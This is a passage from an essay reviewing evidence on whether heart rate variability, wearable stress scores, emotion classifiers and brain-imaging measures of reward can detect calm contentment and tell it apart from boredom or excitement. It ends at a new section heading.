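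Bylsma, DeMarree and colleagues (2024), in *Resting vagally‐mediated heart rate variability in the laboratory*, measured the resting HRV of 303 adults and then sent them six short surveys a day for a week. The correlation between resting HRV and average positive affect was between 0.05 and 0.07. That would explain at most half of one per cent of the differences between people, and detecting it reliably would take about 2,000 participants. Higher HRV was weakly associated with less rumination and less use of distraction to escape feelings. The researchers suggest that HRV may reflect how people regulate bad feelings more than how many good ones they have. That fits Sloan's result for negative affect. It also fits Koval, Ogrinz and colleagues (2013), who found in *Affective Instability in Daily Life Is Predicted by Resting Heart Rate Variability* that people with higher resting HRV had steadier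 positive moods, although a later study of people with chronic pain and healthy volunteers found no such relation.

The two large null results don't rule out a relation with calm. Sloan and colleagues used the PANAS and another mood questionnaire, and Bylsma and colleagues asked only how active, interested, excited and strong people felt. Someone who spent the week contentedly reading in the garden could have scored near the minimum on all four of those feelings.

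Denk, Pruessner and colleagues (2026) did ask about contentment in *Cardiac synchrony, peer relationships, and affective experiences in children during group interactions*. They recorded the heart activity of classmates aged 10 to 13 while the children rested, heard a story about bullying and discussed it in small groups. After the discussion, each child marked a square on a grid to show how good or bad and how excited or unexcited they felt. Among the 139 children in the analysis, high-frequency HRV was higher in those who felt better and lower in those who felt more excited, as expected if calm goes with high HRV. But it was not significantly related to contentment (p = 0.27).

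This is weaker evidence against contentment than it looks. The children were asked how content they felt with their group, not how content they felt in general. The statistical model also included how good, safe and stressed they felt, so contentment could only account for whatever those answers left unexplained. The children were also all close in age, which removes one of the largest sources of difference between adults and may be why the pattern for pleasantness and arousal appeared at all.

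The relation may not be linear either. In a 2017 study of 91 young women, Duarte and Pinto-Gouveia found an inverted U, with high-frequency HRV peaking at moderate levels of pleasant feeling. The title of their paper ties the curve to feeling safe and content. In a later study of 305 undergraduates, women followed the same kind of curve, while in men RMSSD rose steadily with positive affect. One proposed explanation is that moderate pleasant feeling restores vagal activity best. If the curve is real, a score based on HRV would rank the most contented women below the moderately contented ones. But small groups at the extremes can easily produce a curve by chance, and the studies differ on whom it applies to.

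### Age, fitness and medication

Among the adults Bylsma and colleagues recorded, resting RMSSD averaged 29 ms but ranged from 3 to 102 ms. Age was by far the strongest predictor they measured. Older people had lower HRV, with correlations between −0.38 and −0.53, so age alone explained 14 to 28 per cent of the variation between people. If people also feel calm more often as they get older, a comparison that ignored age would make calm seem linked to low HRV.

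Fitness could mislead in the opposite direction. Murakami, Goto and colleagues (2025), in *Heart Rate Variability*, studied 49 young adults and found that HRV was related to both regular physical activity and well-being in the sense of functioning well. A person who runs three times a week may have high HRV and feel good about her life without one causing the other. Body mass index is also related to HRV. Among the schoolchildren, a higher index went with lower HRV, and this correlation (−0.30) was stronger than any Bylsma and colleagues found for feelings.

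Medications also affect HRV, including beta-blockers, which slow the heart. Bylsma and colleagues excluded people who took statins or corticosteroids because of possible effects on the heart. Participants who took a common type of antidepressant had slightly lower HRV, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for age and other factors. Antidepressants complicate the use of HRV to measure happiness, since people often take them because they are unhappy.

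Controlling breathing made little difference to HRV in that study. Participants rested twice, once while watching scenes of Yosemite National Park and once while breathing in time with a guide at 12 breaths a minute. Average RMSSD was 29 ms both times, and people who scored high on one recording tended to score high on the other (r = 0.88). This is reassuring for quiet resting sessions but not for daily life, where people talk, sigh, sing and climb stairs. Talking is a particular problem in the laboratory because many stress tasks require a speech, and Schneider and colleagues note that speaking can distort HRV readings.

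The claim that calm people have high HRV lacks good support, though the best data measure calm too coarsely to refute it. Even if the relation exists, it is probably small compared with the effect of age, and comparing two people's RMSSD readings would be a poor way to tell which of them is more content.

### Recording at night

Recording HRV during sleep avoids most of the problems caused by movement, posture and talking. In a 2015 study of 63 adults, Schwerdtfeger and colleagues found that people who felt more calm and relaxed during the day had higher RMSSD that night. This is the best evidence that calmer people have higher HRV, though the sample is small and the earlier study by Schwerdtfeger and Gerteis found no such relation during the day.

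In a longer study with less encouraging results, Ungaro, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) gave 39 adults a wristband for three months and had them answer true-or-false questions every day (*Disconnection Between Self-Reported Wellbeing and Heart Rate Variability from Wearables*). The table compares their average overnight RMSSD by answer.

| Daily statement | RMSSD when true (ms) | RMSSD when false (ms) |
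|---|---|---|
| Felt stressed | 63.5 | 63.1 |
| Felt nervous or anxious | 62.9 | 63.7 |
| Felt energized | 64.1 | 66.9 |
| Felt emotionally and mentally stable | 64.0 | 60.7 |
| Felt sick or ill | 59.3 | 61.9 |
| Drank alcohol | 54.5 | 66.2 |

Stress and nervousness made no detectable difference. HRV was lower on days when people felt energized, which agrees with the results for activated feelings in daily life. Alcohol made a difference of nearly 12 ms, more than three times the difference for feeling emotionally stable. PepsiCo funded the study and employed the researchers, but the more serious weakness is that the analysis pooled the days of all 39 people without accounting for many days coming from the same person. Someone with low HRV who drank often would widen the gap for alcohol even if drinking did not affect their HRV. The study also had no question about calm.

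Ungaro and colleagues contrast their results with those of a 14-day study in which people recorded their HRV each morning with a chest strap. In that study, higher HRV was associated with less stress and fatigue, and most strongly with better sleep. Poor sleep can leave a person both tense and low in HRV the next morning, so it may explain some of the apparent link between stress and HRV. The same ambiguity affects the recovery and stress scores that consumer devices calculate from overnight HRV.

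## How wearables and emotion classifiers score calm states

Software cleans the signal from a wrist sensor, compares it with the wearer's baseline, extracts features and converts them into a number or a label such as "stressed". Any of these steps can remove evidence of calm, usually unintentionally, because the procedures detect departures from rest and calm differs little from rest.

### From the sensor to the score

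*FEEL* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) put 19 public data sets through one procedure, so it is a good guide to the steps. It used two signals that a wristband can record. The first is skin conductance. The second is the amount of light the skin reflects when a sensor shines light into it. This changes with each pulse of blood, so software can use it to work out heart rate and HRV.

Researchers clean the recordings first, because a moving arm or a loose electrode changes the reading for reasons unrelated to feeling. Singh and colleagues cut skin conductance recordings into 15-second pieces and ran a program that flags distorted ones. A person who sits still gives a clean recording, so this step should favour calm. But HRV, the one signal here that might rise with calm, depends on the exact timing of each pulse, which movement easily distorts. Singh and colleagues cite errors averaging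 more than 30 milliseconds, about as large as the average resting RMSSD, a measure of HRV, in the adults Bylsma and colleagues recorded.

The software then adjusts for differences between people. Singh and colleagues scaled each person's features against that person's own range:

scaled value = (value − person's lowest value) ÷ (person's highest value − person's lowest value)

Suppose the woman's skin conductance on her Saturday was 2 microsiemens in the garden, 2.2 while she ironed, 8 at the match and 10 when the car nearly hit her. Scaled from her lowest reading to her highest, these become 0, 0.03, 0.75 and 1. Her least activated hour gets a zero however she felt, and the ironing gets nearly the same. A zero does not mean she was unhappy, and a program could in principle learn that low values can be pleasant.

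Next, the software separates the slow drift in skin conductance from the short peaks. One rule that Singh and colleagues used counts any rise of at least 0.01 microsiemens as a peak. Fifteen minutes of contentment may contain very few peaks, but so may fifteen minutes of boredom or a nap.

The software summarises each stretch of signal as a list of features. Of the 15 that Singh and colleagues took from skin conductance, seven describe the peaks, and most of the others describe how far or how fast the signal changes. When skin conductance barely changes, these features give little indication of why, so any bodily sign of calm has to come mostly from the pulse, the signal that body movement disturbs most. The pulse features include heart rate and 34 HRV statistics, but not RMSSD.

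A classifier is a program that assigns a category to a recording. It learns from examples that someone has already labelled, and it can choose only from those labels. For a new recording, it picks the label that fits best, or the software turns the recording's features into a number on a scale. A contented person may be classed as "neutral", "low arousal" or "not stressed", depending on which labels the researchers chose, and none of these indicates that she feels good.

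### Four feelings and two signals

Suppose a researcher records one person's heart rate and skin conductance in four states and measures how far each signal is from its resting level, in units of that person's usual variation. The simplest score is the average of these two differences.

| State | Heart rate | Skin conductance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | +1.6 | +1.4 | +1.50 |
| Excitement | +1.5 | +1.2 | +1.35 |
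| Contentment | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.25 |
| Boredom | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.25 |

As a happiness proxy, the average ranks fear first and makes contentment and boredom equal. It puts both below rest.

Weighting the signals differently does not help. Let the score be a × heart rate + b × skin conductance, where a and b can be any numbers, including negative ones. A good happiness score should at least meet these conditions:

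- Excitement scores above fear, which requires a < −2b.
- Contentment scores above boredom, which requires a < b.
- Excitement scores above boredom, which requires 1.7a + 1.5b > 0.

If b is zero or positive, the first condition requires a to be so negative that the third fails. If b is negative, the second condition requires a to be negative too, and the third fails again. No weights satisfy all three conditions, so no weighted sum of these readings can rank both pleasant states above both unpleasant ones.

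No two rows of the table are identical, so a more flexible classifier could draw a boundary around each state, but fluctuations in real readings would make some states hard to tell apart. If each signal varies around its average with a standard deviation of 0.5, independently of the other, the best possible classifier using one reading of each signal would distinguish excitement from contentment 99 per cent of the time. It would distinguish excitement from fear only 59 per cent of the time and contentment from boredom 56 per cent of the time, where guessing gives 50. Reaching 90 per cent on contentment and boredom would take more than 80 independent readings of each state, and the small average difference between them would have to stay constant throughout.

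### Calm in the training data

How well a classifier recognizes calm depends first on whether its training data include examples of it. WESAD, one of the most widely used data sets, includes a calm condition. Fifteen people, 12 of them men, wore a wristband and a chest sensor in a laboratory. They read neutral material as a baseline, watched funny videos, and took a stress test that involved public speaking and mental arithmetic. They also meditated with guided breathing in two phases, and after each phase they filled in questionnaires about their feelings, as *AffectEval* (2025) describes.

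Later researchers have often dropped the meditation condition from WESAD. *Human Heterogeneity Invariant Stress Sensing* (2025) keeps only baseline and stress. *From Stress to Affect* (2026) describes WESAD as an experiment designed to elicit baseline, stress and amusement, without mentioning meditation, and *Artifact Annotations Partially Substitute for Per-User Calibration* (2026) lists the same three labels. A classifier trained on these three labels has amusement as its only pleasant state. It would have to label a happy meditator as amused, stressed or neutral, and neutral would probably be the closest match.

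*State-specific respiratory signatures for affective and stress recognition* (2026) kept the meditation recordings, which supplied 478 of its 1,984 stretches of breathing data, but for its main task it merged meditation with baseline and amusement into a single "non-stress" class. This suits a device meant to warn people about stress, but it puts laughing, reading and meditating in one category. It also makes accuracy easy to misread, because a program that always answered "non-stress" would be right 77 per cent of the time. The study also compared each state with all the others, but guided breathing could make meditation recognisable from breathing data whether or not the person enjoyed it.

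Singh and colleagues had to fit all 19 data sets into the same two dimensions, arousal (high or low) and valence (positive or negative). Where participants had not rated their own feelings, the team inferred the labels from the task, which led to inconsistent labels for quiet states. They coded the quiet reading in WESAD as unpleasant because people might have been nervous about what was coming. But they coded the rest period in UBFC-Phys as pleasant, although those participants also went on to a speech and an arithmetic task. In a third data set, of people watching film clips, they coded neutral states as unpleasant.

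Researchers often apply the label for quiet, pleasant feeling to periods when people are simply not under much pressure. Among hospital nurses, it covered all the time outside the episodes they had reported as stressful. In a study of public speaking, it covered periods of low stress, and in a study of mental workload, it covered the easiest version of a memory task. Some of these people may have been content, but others were surely bored, tired or distracted.

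Some of the models that Singh and colleagues tested match bodily signals to written descriptions of each class. The description for low arousal lists peacefulness and relaxation alongside neutral feeling, boredom and lack of interest. The descriptions for the four-way task separate contentment from boredom, but they describe the quiet, pleasant emotions as "subtle" and the happiness in that class as "mild", while they describe high-arousal pleasure as involving "strong physical activation". This wording treats calm as a weak form of pleasure, though a person can be deeply content.

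### Relaxing films and boring films

*A dataset of continuous affect annotations and physiological signals for emotion analysis* (Sharma, Castellini and colleagues, 2019) presents CASE, a data set that offers a more direct comparison. Thirty people aged 22 to 37 watched eight film clips, two each meant to be amusing, boring, relaxing and frightening. The relaxing clips showed a beach with music and the Zambezi, while the boring ones were about travel skills and the Japanese way of preparing tea. A two-minute blue screen separated the clips, and each participant saw them in a different order. While watching, people moved a joystick to show how pleasant and how activated they felt.

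Sharma and colleagues then compared eight bodily measures across the four kinds of film, after adjusting for each person's average and spread. The measures included heart rate, skin-conductance peaks, breathing rate and the activity of the muscles used in smiling and frowning. Frightening films raised heart rate and skin-conductance peaks, and amusing ones raised breathing rate and smiling-muscle activity. Boring and relaxing films produced similar values on all eight measures, even smiling-muscle activity, which is close to the tie in the invented example.

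The films may partly explain the similar bodily readings. Viewers using a joystick rated both the boring and the relaxing clips as low in arousal and middling in pleasantness. A clip of someone preparing tea, meant to be boring, may well relax people, and a clip of a beach with soft music, meant to be relaxing, may bore them. If the two kinds of clip produced much the same feelings, CASE cannot show whether strong contentment and strong boredom produce similar readings.

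In the rating scale described in *Continuous Emotion Recognition Using EDA-Graphs*, arousal ran from calm at 0.5 to excited at 9.5. A bored viewer who wanted to report low arousal therefore had to move the joystick towards "calm", so that label could not also identify a distinct pleasant feeling.

### How well classifiers do with new people

The fairest test of a classifier uses people it has never seen. With 15 participants, researchers train it on 14, test it on the other one, and repeat this until everyone has been the test person once. Many report the result as an F1 score. Precision is the share of the program's "pleasant" answers that are right, and recall is the share of truly pleasant moments that it finds:

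F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a program labels ten moments pleasant, is right about eight and misses eight other pleasant moments, its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is about 0.62. A perfect score on each measure is 1.

Singh and colleagues tested 16 models on each data set, always on people who were not in the training data. These are the best scores on WESAD and CASE from any combination of model and signal.

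| Task | WESAD | CASE |
|---|---|---|
| High or low arousal | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Pleasant or unpleasant | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| All four combinations | 0.99 | 0.50 |

The WESAD results seem to contradict everything above. To score 0.99 on the four-way task, a model had to separate meditation, coded as quiet and pleasant, from neutral reading, coded as quiet and unpleasant, so bodily signals evidently differed between the two.

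But the classifiers may have distinguished activities rather than feelings, since nobody had shown that the readers felt bad. Each of the four categories corresponded to exactly one task, and one task involved breathing instructions. Each person's recordings all came from a single session, so slow drift in skin conductance could also indicate when a recording was made. Scaling a new person's features by her own highest and lowest values also helps, but this is possible only after she has been through every condition, including the stress test. A new owner's watch has no such record. Fifteen people is also a very small sample.

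Oliver and Dakshit (2025) found WESAD much harder in *The Personalization Gap in Wearable Stress Detection*, although they were detecting stress, which should be easier to recognise than contentment. Accuracy on people left out of the training data ranged from 55 to 83 per cent, depending on the signals. It rose to between 99.73 and 99.95 per cent when the training data also included recordings from the test person. They interpret the gap as a measure of how much performance depends on having the test person's data in training, but warn that this is hard to separate from features of the day because each person was recorded in only one session. A high published accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the training data included the people tested.

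The CASE results are more relevant because viewers rated their own feelings. An F1 of 0.50 on four categories is better than guessing, which would give about 0.25 if the categories were equally common. On pleasantness alone, the best model reached 0.54, close to chance for a two-way choice. The weak results are partly due to the labels. Singh and colleagues called a clip pleasant if its rating was above the overall average and unpleasant if it was below, so a relaxing film rated 5.4 would have counted as unpleasant against an average of 5.5. The sensors may also have performed badly. The cleaning program flagged almost 99 per cent of the skin-conductance segments, but that is strange for seated people wearing laboratory equipment, and the program itself may have been at fault.

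Across all 19 data sets, the best F1 scores from skin conductance averaged 0.68 for arousal and 0.66 for valence (pleasantness). Singh and colleagues picked the best of 16 models after seeing the results, which inflates both averages. In several data sets, including the nurses' and UBFC-Phys, their rules also labeled every high-arousal stretch unpleasant and every low-arousal stretch pleasant, so a program could score well on valence by detecting arousal alone. The published counts do not fully match those rules. For UBFC-Phys they give 208 high-arousal stretches and 344 unpleasant ones, which should be the same number.

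Models also did poorly when Singh and colleagues trained them on labels taken from the task and tested them on people's own reports, with best F1 scores of 0.63 for arousal and 0.59 for valence. A model can learn which feelings a task was meant to produce without learning much about what people felt. Singh and colleagues caution that good laboratory results may not carry over to daily life, and that reducing varied emotions to two dimensions may hide important distinctions.

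A classifier can probably tell a meditating person from one giving a speech, and perhaps from one reading. Few studies have tested whether it can tell a contented person from a bored one when both are doing the same thing, and the results from CASE are not very encouraging.

### Scores that count activation as stress

About 455 million people used a smartwatch in 2024, according to Leiden University (2025), and many of these watches give their owners a stress score. The score uses the same signals but treats activation as bad. *Are you stressed or just excited?* describes smartwatch "stress levels" as a measure of the body's arousal.

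The best-studied example is Garmin's stress score, which combines heart rate, HRV and movement into a number from 0 to 100, according to the company documentation summarised in *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* (Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues, 2025). Garmin calls 0 to 25 a resting state, 26 to 50 low stress, 51 to 75 medium stress and 76 to 100 high stress. The watches in the study produced a new value every three minutes. Firstbeat Technologies owns the calculation and has published a white paper, but outsiders do not have enough detail to reproduce the score. A second Garmin score, the "body battery", is meant to show the wearer's remaining energy, on the assumption that stress and sympathetic activity drain it.

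If the average in the four-state example were a stress score, excitement would score 90 per cent as high as fear, and contentment and boredom would now tie for the best score. The woman's watch might show high stress during the late goal and rest during her afternoon in the garden. It might show the same rest if she had spent the afternoon bored, staring at the wall.

Siepe and colleagues tested how well the Garmin score matches what people feel. Students in the Netherlands wore the watch for 85 days and answered short phone surveys four times a day, in which they rated the statement "I feel stressed right now" from 1 to 7. For the 730 students with enough data on stress, the researchers averaged the watch's score over the half-hour around each survey and tested whether this average was higher when a student felt more stressed than usual.

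The watch's score rose only slightly with students' felt stress. Each extra point of felt stress went with 0.49 more points on the watch's 100-point scale, so moving from the lowest answer to the highest would add about 3 points. The standardised link was 0.026, where 1 would be a perfect match. Time of day mattered far more, with evening scores about 23 points higher than morning ones. The link also differed between students, and if it varied as the statistical model assumes, the watch's score fell as felt stress rose for roughly a third of them.

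This result is fairly robust. Siepe and colleagues repeated the analysis with 15 combinations of time window and timing, and the link ranged from 0.17 to 0.67 points, never large. The surveys and watches agreed better on sleep. Students who said they had slept well had usually slept longer according to the watch, with a standardised link of 0.26, ten times as strong as the one for stress. The main limits are that the team did not preregister its analysis, about four-fifths of the wider sample were women, and the study excluded people with moderate or severe depression. Most students also reported little stress most of the time, which makes a link harder to find.

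Siepe and colleagues suggest that the mismatch may arise because excitement raises heart rate and lowers HRV, which the watch scores as stress. They cite earlier studies that linked such measures to both pleasant and unpleasant feelings. This explanation is plausible and fits the HRV results from daily life, but their analysis did not compare the score with excitement. They also note that bodily stress and felt stress may differ. After a vaccination, for example, people's Garmin stress scores stayed high for a while even if they reported no side effects. The mismatch could also arise because a single survey question is an imperfect measure of felt stress.

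Garmin's stress score may add little to the signals it is calculated from. *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (2025) reports that the score correlated with heart rate and RMSSD, as expected. Of the physiological measures studied, heart rate had the strongest link with how stressed people felt, while the Garmin score was only marginally useful for predicting those feelings.

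Siepe and colleagues found that 56.7 per cent of all the watch's stress values fell between 0 and 25, with an abrupt cutoff in the distribution at 25, the top of the resting band. They speculate that the company may want to avoid telling people too often that they are stressed. More than half of the readings therefore carry the same reassuring label, whether the wearer is happy, bored or ill in bed. The watch returns a negative code instead of a stress value when it has too little data or detects exercise, so a brisk, contented walk after lunch may be missing from the wearer's record.

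## Brain measures of reward and quiet pleasure

Brain activity is another possible measure of contentment, since pulse, sweat and HRV are only loosely tied to what a person feels. Researchers have mostly studied the brain regions that respond to rewards such as food and money. Much of the activity there reflects how strongly a reward attracts a person rather than how much they enjoy having it.

### Wanting without liking

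In the 1950s, rats at McGill University repeatedly pressed a lever to send a small electric current into their own brains. The researchers concluded that the current felt good. Others later found that this kind of reward-seeking depends on dopamine, a chemical that some brain cells use to signal to others, and dopamine came to be known as the brain's pleasure chemical. *Endogenous opioids in the olfactory tubercle and their roles in olfaction*, a 2024 review, calls this a common misunderstanding. Lever pressing shows that a rat will work for the current, but it does not prove that the rat enjoys it.

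Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, and his colleagues wanted a sign of pleasure that did not depend on effort. They trickled sugar solution into rats' mouths, so the rats only had to taste it, and counted their facial movements. Rats respond to sweetness with rhythmic tongue movements and to bitterness with a gape. Monkeys, apes and human infants make many of the same faces, according to *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*. Berridge calls these reactions "liking" and the motivational pull of a reward "wanting". He uses quotation marks because a rat may have either without being conscious of it.

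Changing the rats' dopamine affected how much they sought food but not how they reacted to its taste. Rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in their reward regions stopped seeking food and would have starved without tube feeding, yet they reacted to the taste of sugar as before. In 2000, Cindy Wyvell and Berridge instead raised dopamine by injecting amphetamine into the nucleus accumbens, a small region deep in the front of the brain. When the rats then met a signal they had learned to associate with sugar, they pressed a lever for sugar much more than usual, but their faces showed no extra pleasure when they tasted it.

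Opioids, the brain's own morphine-like chemicals, can increase liking in only a few places in the brain. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* describes an experiment in which researchers injected an opioid drug at many points in one part of the rat accumbens. In a spot of about one cubic millimetre, the drug tripled the rats' liking reactions to sugar. In a similar-sized spot further back it reduced them, and everywhere else it left them unchanged. But the rats ate two to eight times as much as usual wherever researchers injected the drug, so appetite would have been a misleading measure of pleasure at most of the sites.

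Effort can rise without pleasure because the two depend on partly different mechanisms. Dopamine changes how hard an animal will work for a reward, even when the reward tastes no better. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge describes the liking circuits as small and fragile and the wanting system as large and robust, and suggests this may be why intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires.

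These experiments show that a measure of approach is not a measure of pleasure, which matters for calm because calm involves so little approach. They do not study contentment directly. The liking they measure is a reaction to sweetness that lasts a few seconds, and there is no equivalent facial sign that a rat is resting happily.

### Excited anticipation and the nucleus accumbens

In people, researchers usually study reward with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen that follow brain cell activity. They commonly use activity in the nucleus accumbens, or in the ventral striatum, the larger region that contains it, as a measure of reward.

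Brian Knutson, a neuroscientist at Stanford, developed one of the standard tasks. A symbol on a screen shows the player how much money is at stake. After a delay of a couple of seconds, a target flashes, and the player wins by pressing a button before it disappears. The delay lets researchers separate waiting for a reward from getting one. In a 2001 experiment with eight volunteers, accumbens activity during the delay rose with the amount they might win, and so did the happiness they reported on seeing the symbol. Possible losses raised neither. When the money arrives, activity tends to increase instead in the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead.

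In 2008, Knutson and Stephanie Greer pooled studies of this kind and found that the accumbens was more active when people expected to gain money than when they expected to lose it. They also reviewed evidence linking accumbens activity to "positive arousal", a combination of how pleasant and how activated people say they feel. Knutson's laboratory typically subtracts each person's average from their ratings, then calculates positive arousal with the same formula as Watson and Tellegen's positive affect. If accumbens activity followed positive arousal exactly, it would be about the same in a calm person as in someone who felt nothing.

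However, the link with positive arousal does not prove that the accumbens does not respond to calm pleasure. A chance of winning five dollars is both more pleasant and more exciting than a chance of winning twenty cents, so ratings of pleasantness and excitement rise together across the symbols. Separating them would require a reward that people find very pleasant but unexciting, and money in a game of speed meets neither condition.

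Wu, Bossaerts and Knutson (2011), in *The Affective Impact of Financial Skewness on Neural Activity and Choice*, came closer to isolating the thrill by comparing gambles with the same average payoff and variance but different skews. For example, a 20 per cent chance of winning $8 with an 80 per cent chance of losing $2 has an average of zero and a variance of 16, as does an 80 per cent chance of winning $2 with a 20 per cent chance of losing $8. Gambles with a small chance of a large win produced more accumbens activity and more positive arousal, and people preferred them. Since the average payoffs were the same, the extra activity seems to come from the prospect of a big win.

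Rewards that people merely enjoy may produce less accumbens activity beforehand. In *Dissociation between the processing of humorous and monetary rewards*, the accumbens was more active when people were waiting for money than when they were waiting for something funny. Waiting for humour, compared with waiting for nothing, raised activity in the left amygdala and the left anterior cingulate cortex. *Anticipatory pleasure predicts effective connectivity in the mesolimbic system* found that the prospect of money strengthened signalling from the midbrain to the accumbens in healthy adolescents, more so in those who said they generally enjoy looking forward to things (r = 0.65).

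So a scanner at the football match would probably record more accumbens activity while the woman waited for a penalty kick than during her whole afternoon in the garden. That reading would have some value, because looking forward to something can be a pleasure in itself, as *The Role of Mu-Opioids for Reward and Threat Processing in Humans* points out. But it would be a poor guide to which part of her Saturday she liked best.

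### Excited and calm faces in the scanner

The accumbens may also respond to different things depending on what a person values. Park, Tsai and colleagues tested this in young women at universities near San Francisco (*Neural evidence for cultural differences in the valuation of positive facial expressions*, 2016). They drew on affect valuation theory, which holds that culture shapes how people want to feel more than how they actually feel. The team recruited 22 European Americans and 27 Chinese women who had moved to North America as adults, and analysed 19 from each group after excluding the others, mostly for head movement and software faults.

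In the scanner, each woman saw 48 computer-generated faces twice, for two seconds each time, and rated how familiar each face seemed or how good a leader the person would be. The faces were White or Asian and male or female, and their expressions ranged from no smile to a broad smile. Park and colleagues counted the two broader smiles as excited, and the slight smile and the unsmiling face as calm. Outside the scanner, the Chinese women said they wanted to feel calm, peaceful, relaxed and serene more than the European Americans did (1.25 against 0.97). These scores were ipsatized, meaning that they express a rating relative to the same person's average. The groups did not differ in how much they wanted to feel excited.

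| Activity in the ventral striatum (per cent signal change) | Calm faces | Excited faces |
|---|---|---|
| European American women (19) | −0.05 | −0.06 |
| Chinese women (19) | −0.01 | −0.07 |

The paper's summary, that European Americans showed greater activity to excited than to calm faces "than did Chinese", is easy to misread. The European Americans responded almost identically to both kinds of face. The difference came from the Chinese women, whose activity was lower for excited faces than for calm ones. The fusiform gyrus, a region that responds to faces, showed no group difference, so the Chinese women were probably not just paying more attention to the calm faces.

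With two groups of 19, the study could reliably detect only large differences, of about 0.9 standard deviations. The second test (p = 0.033) does not independently confirm the first, because the researchers measured activity at the spots where a whole-brain scan had already shown the groups to differ. One of the two spots in the ventral striatum covered 14 of the small cubes that make up a scan, just above the minimum of 13. Half of the faces labeled "calm" were unsmiling and may seem blank or cold instead.

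An average of nearly two years later, 29 of the women chose between pairs of the same faces. Those whose ventral striatum had responded relatively more to excited faces chose them more often (r = 0.35). The published p value of 0.030 is one-tailed, and a two-tailed test would give about 0.06. The more the women said they wanted to feel calm, the relatively less activity they had shown for excited faces (r = −0.44).

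A later experiment, *Cultural variation in neural responses to social but not monetary reward outcomes*, used a version of the delay task with 26 European Americans and 27 Chinese participants. Accumbens activity did not differ between the groups while they waited for smiles or money, or when money arrived. It did differ when the smiles appeared, with European Americans responding more to excited ones. This supports the idea that culture affects responses to smiles in particular, although the groups in the first study had responded similarly to excited faces.

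The two experiments are evidence against treating accumbens activity as a simple measure of excitement, because a calm face can produce more activity than an excited one in people who value calm. But seeing a calm face is not the same as feeling calm. People may find a friendly, quiet face attractive because they would like to approach the person, in which case the activity would again reflect wanting.

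### Proposals for a contentment system

Some psychologists think quiet pleasure has its own brain system. Depue and Morrone-Strupinsky (2005), in *A neurobehavioral model of affiliative bonding*, divide reward into two phases. In the approach phase, a person moves towards something she wants. Dopamine drives this phase, sympathetic activity increases, and she feels desire, excitement and energy. The consummatory phase begins when she reaches the goal. Opioids then produce pleasure, gratification and physiological quiescence, a state of rest and sedation with more parasympathetic activity. At the woman's lunch, the approach phase would cover the smell of cooking and the walk to the table, and quiescence would follow the meal.

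The main evidence comes from studies of social bonds. Monkeys given drugs that block opioids asked others to groom them more often, as if each grooming satisfied them less. Women who took an opioid blocker spent more time alone and found company less pleasant. *State-dependent μ-opioid modulation of social motivation*, a review, reports that prairie voles given an opioid blocker in part of the accumbens still mated but were less likely to form a lasting preference for their partner. Most relevant to contentment, Depue and Morrone-Strupinsky cite evidence that drugs that activate opioid receptors in people increase warmth, well-being and "peaceful calmness" and reduce elation, energy and motivation. One chemical system can therefore move people from excitement towards calm, although drugs that reach the whole brain may not reproduce what happens after a good meal.

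There is less evidence that this system is separate from the dopamine system. Some of its opioid sites are in the accumbens, where dopamine also acts, and Depue and Morrone-Strupinsky say that opioids released by social contact strengthen dopamine signalling. A pleasant afternoon with a friend may therefore make a person want to see that friend again. The model also explains only the calm that follows reaching a goal, so it is less useful for understanding tranquillity, which Yan and colleagues describe as peace that does not depend on achievement.

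Opioids do not always bring calm, either. *Opioid-blunted cortisol response to stress is associated with increased negative mood* summarises an account by Løseth and colleagues in which opioids relieve pain and distress in a person who is upset, but underlie the pleasure of company in a person who is already comfortable. The paper's own experiment linked an opioid's dampening of the stress hormone cortisol to worse mood and more wanting of social reward. If opioids simply produced contentment, the dampening should have been linked to better mood and less wanting.

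The British psychologist Paul Gilbert built on Depue and Morrone-Strupinsky's distinction in developing compassion-focused therapy, a treatment for people with strong shame and self-criticism. He describes three systems: one detects threats, one drives people towards goals, and one soothes them when they feel safe and cared for. In his view, people who rely on achievement to feel better are using the drive system for something the soothing system does better, and therapy should strengthen the soothing system. In a 2008 survey of 203 students, Gilbert and his colleagues found that answers fell into three groups: feeling energetic, feeling relaxed, and feeling safe and content. Feeling safe and content had the strongest links with lower depression, anxiety and self-criticism.

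The scheme is plausible and probably useful for explaining to patients why success has not made them feel safe, but it has little support as a claim about the brain. Questionnaire answers can fall into three groups without three systems producing them, and no scanning study has established a network that is active when people feel soothed but not in other pleasant states. Gilbert also associates soothing with parasympathetic activity, but Duarte and Pinto-Gouveia found that HRV was highest at moderate levels of feeling safe and content.

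### Reading calm pleasure from a scan

Moving from brain activity to a feeling is riskier than it looks. Park and colleagues checked their result against Neurosynth, a database that links brain locations to the words researchers use in their papers. It gave a probability of 0.88 that activity at their spot in the right ventral striatum indicated "reward". Neurosynth calculates such figures as if half of all studies concerned reward. Bayes' rule lets us change that assumption:

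odds of reward after seeing the activity = odds beforehand × strength of the evidence

A 0.88 probability of reward corresponds to odds of 7.3 to 1, so if the odds were even beforehand, the evidence multiplied them by 7.3. If only one in ten of the situations in question involved reward, the odds beforehand would be 1 to 9, and the same evidence would give a probability of 0.45. Even knowing for certain that reward was involved would not distinguish wanting from liking.

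*Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, a review of the brain's pleasure networks, suggests that the coding of pleasure may peak in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. An orbitofrontal signal might therefore measure calm pleasure better than an accumbens signal. But before using it to measure contentment, researchers would have to test whether it responds to calm pleasure and can distinguish it from boredom and drowsiness.

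The processing of fMRI scans is another obstacle. The signal drifts slowly for reasons unrelated to the brain, so researchers usually filter out slow changes. Park and colleagues removed changes that take longer than 100 seconds to complete a cycle (below 0.01 Hz). This makes sense for faces shown for two seconds, but it would remove almost all trace of half an hour of steady contentment. Positron emission tomography can follow opioid activity for an hour or more, because it uses a radioactive tracer that competes with the brain's own opioids for the same receptors. But if Løseth and colleagues are right, high opioid activity could mean that a person is comfortable or that she has just been in distress, so researchers would still have to ask her which.

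## Questionnaires that leave calm out, and what they miss

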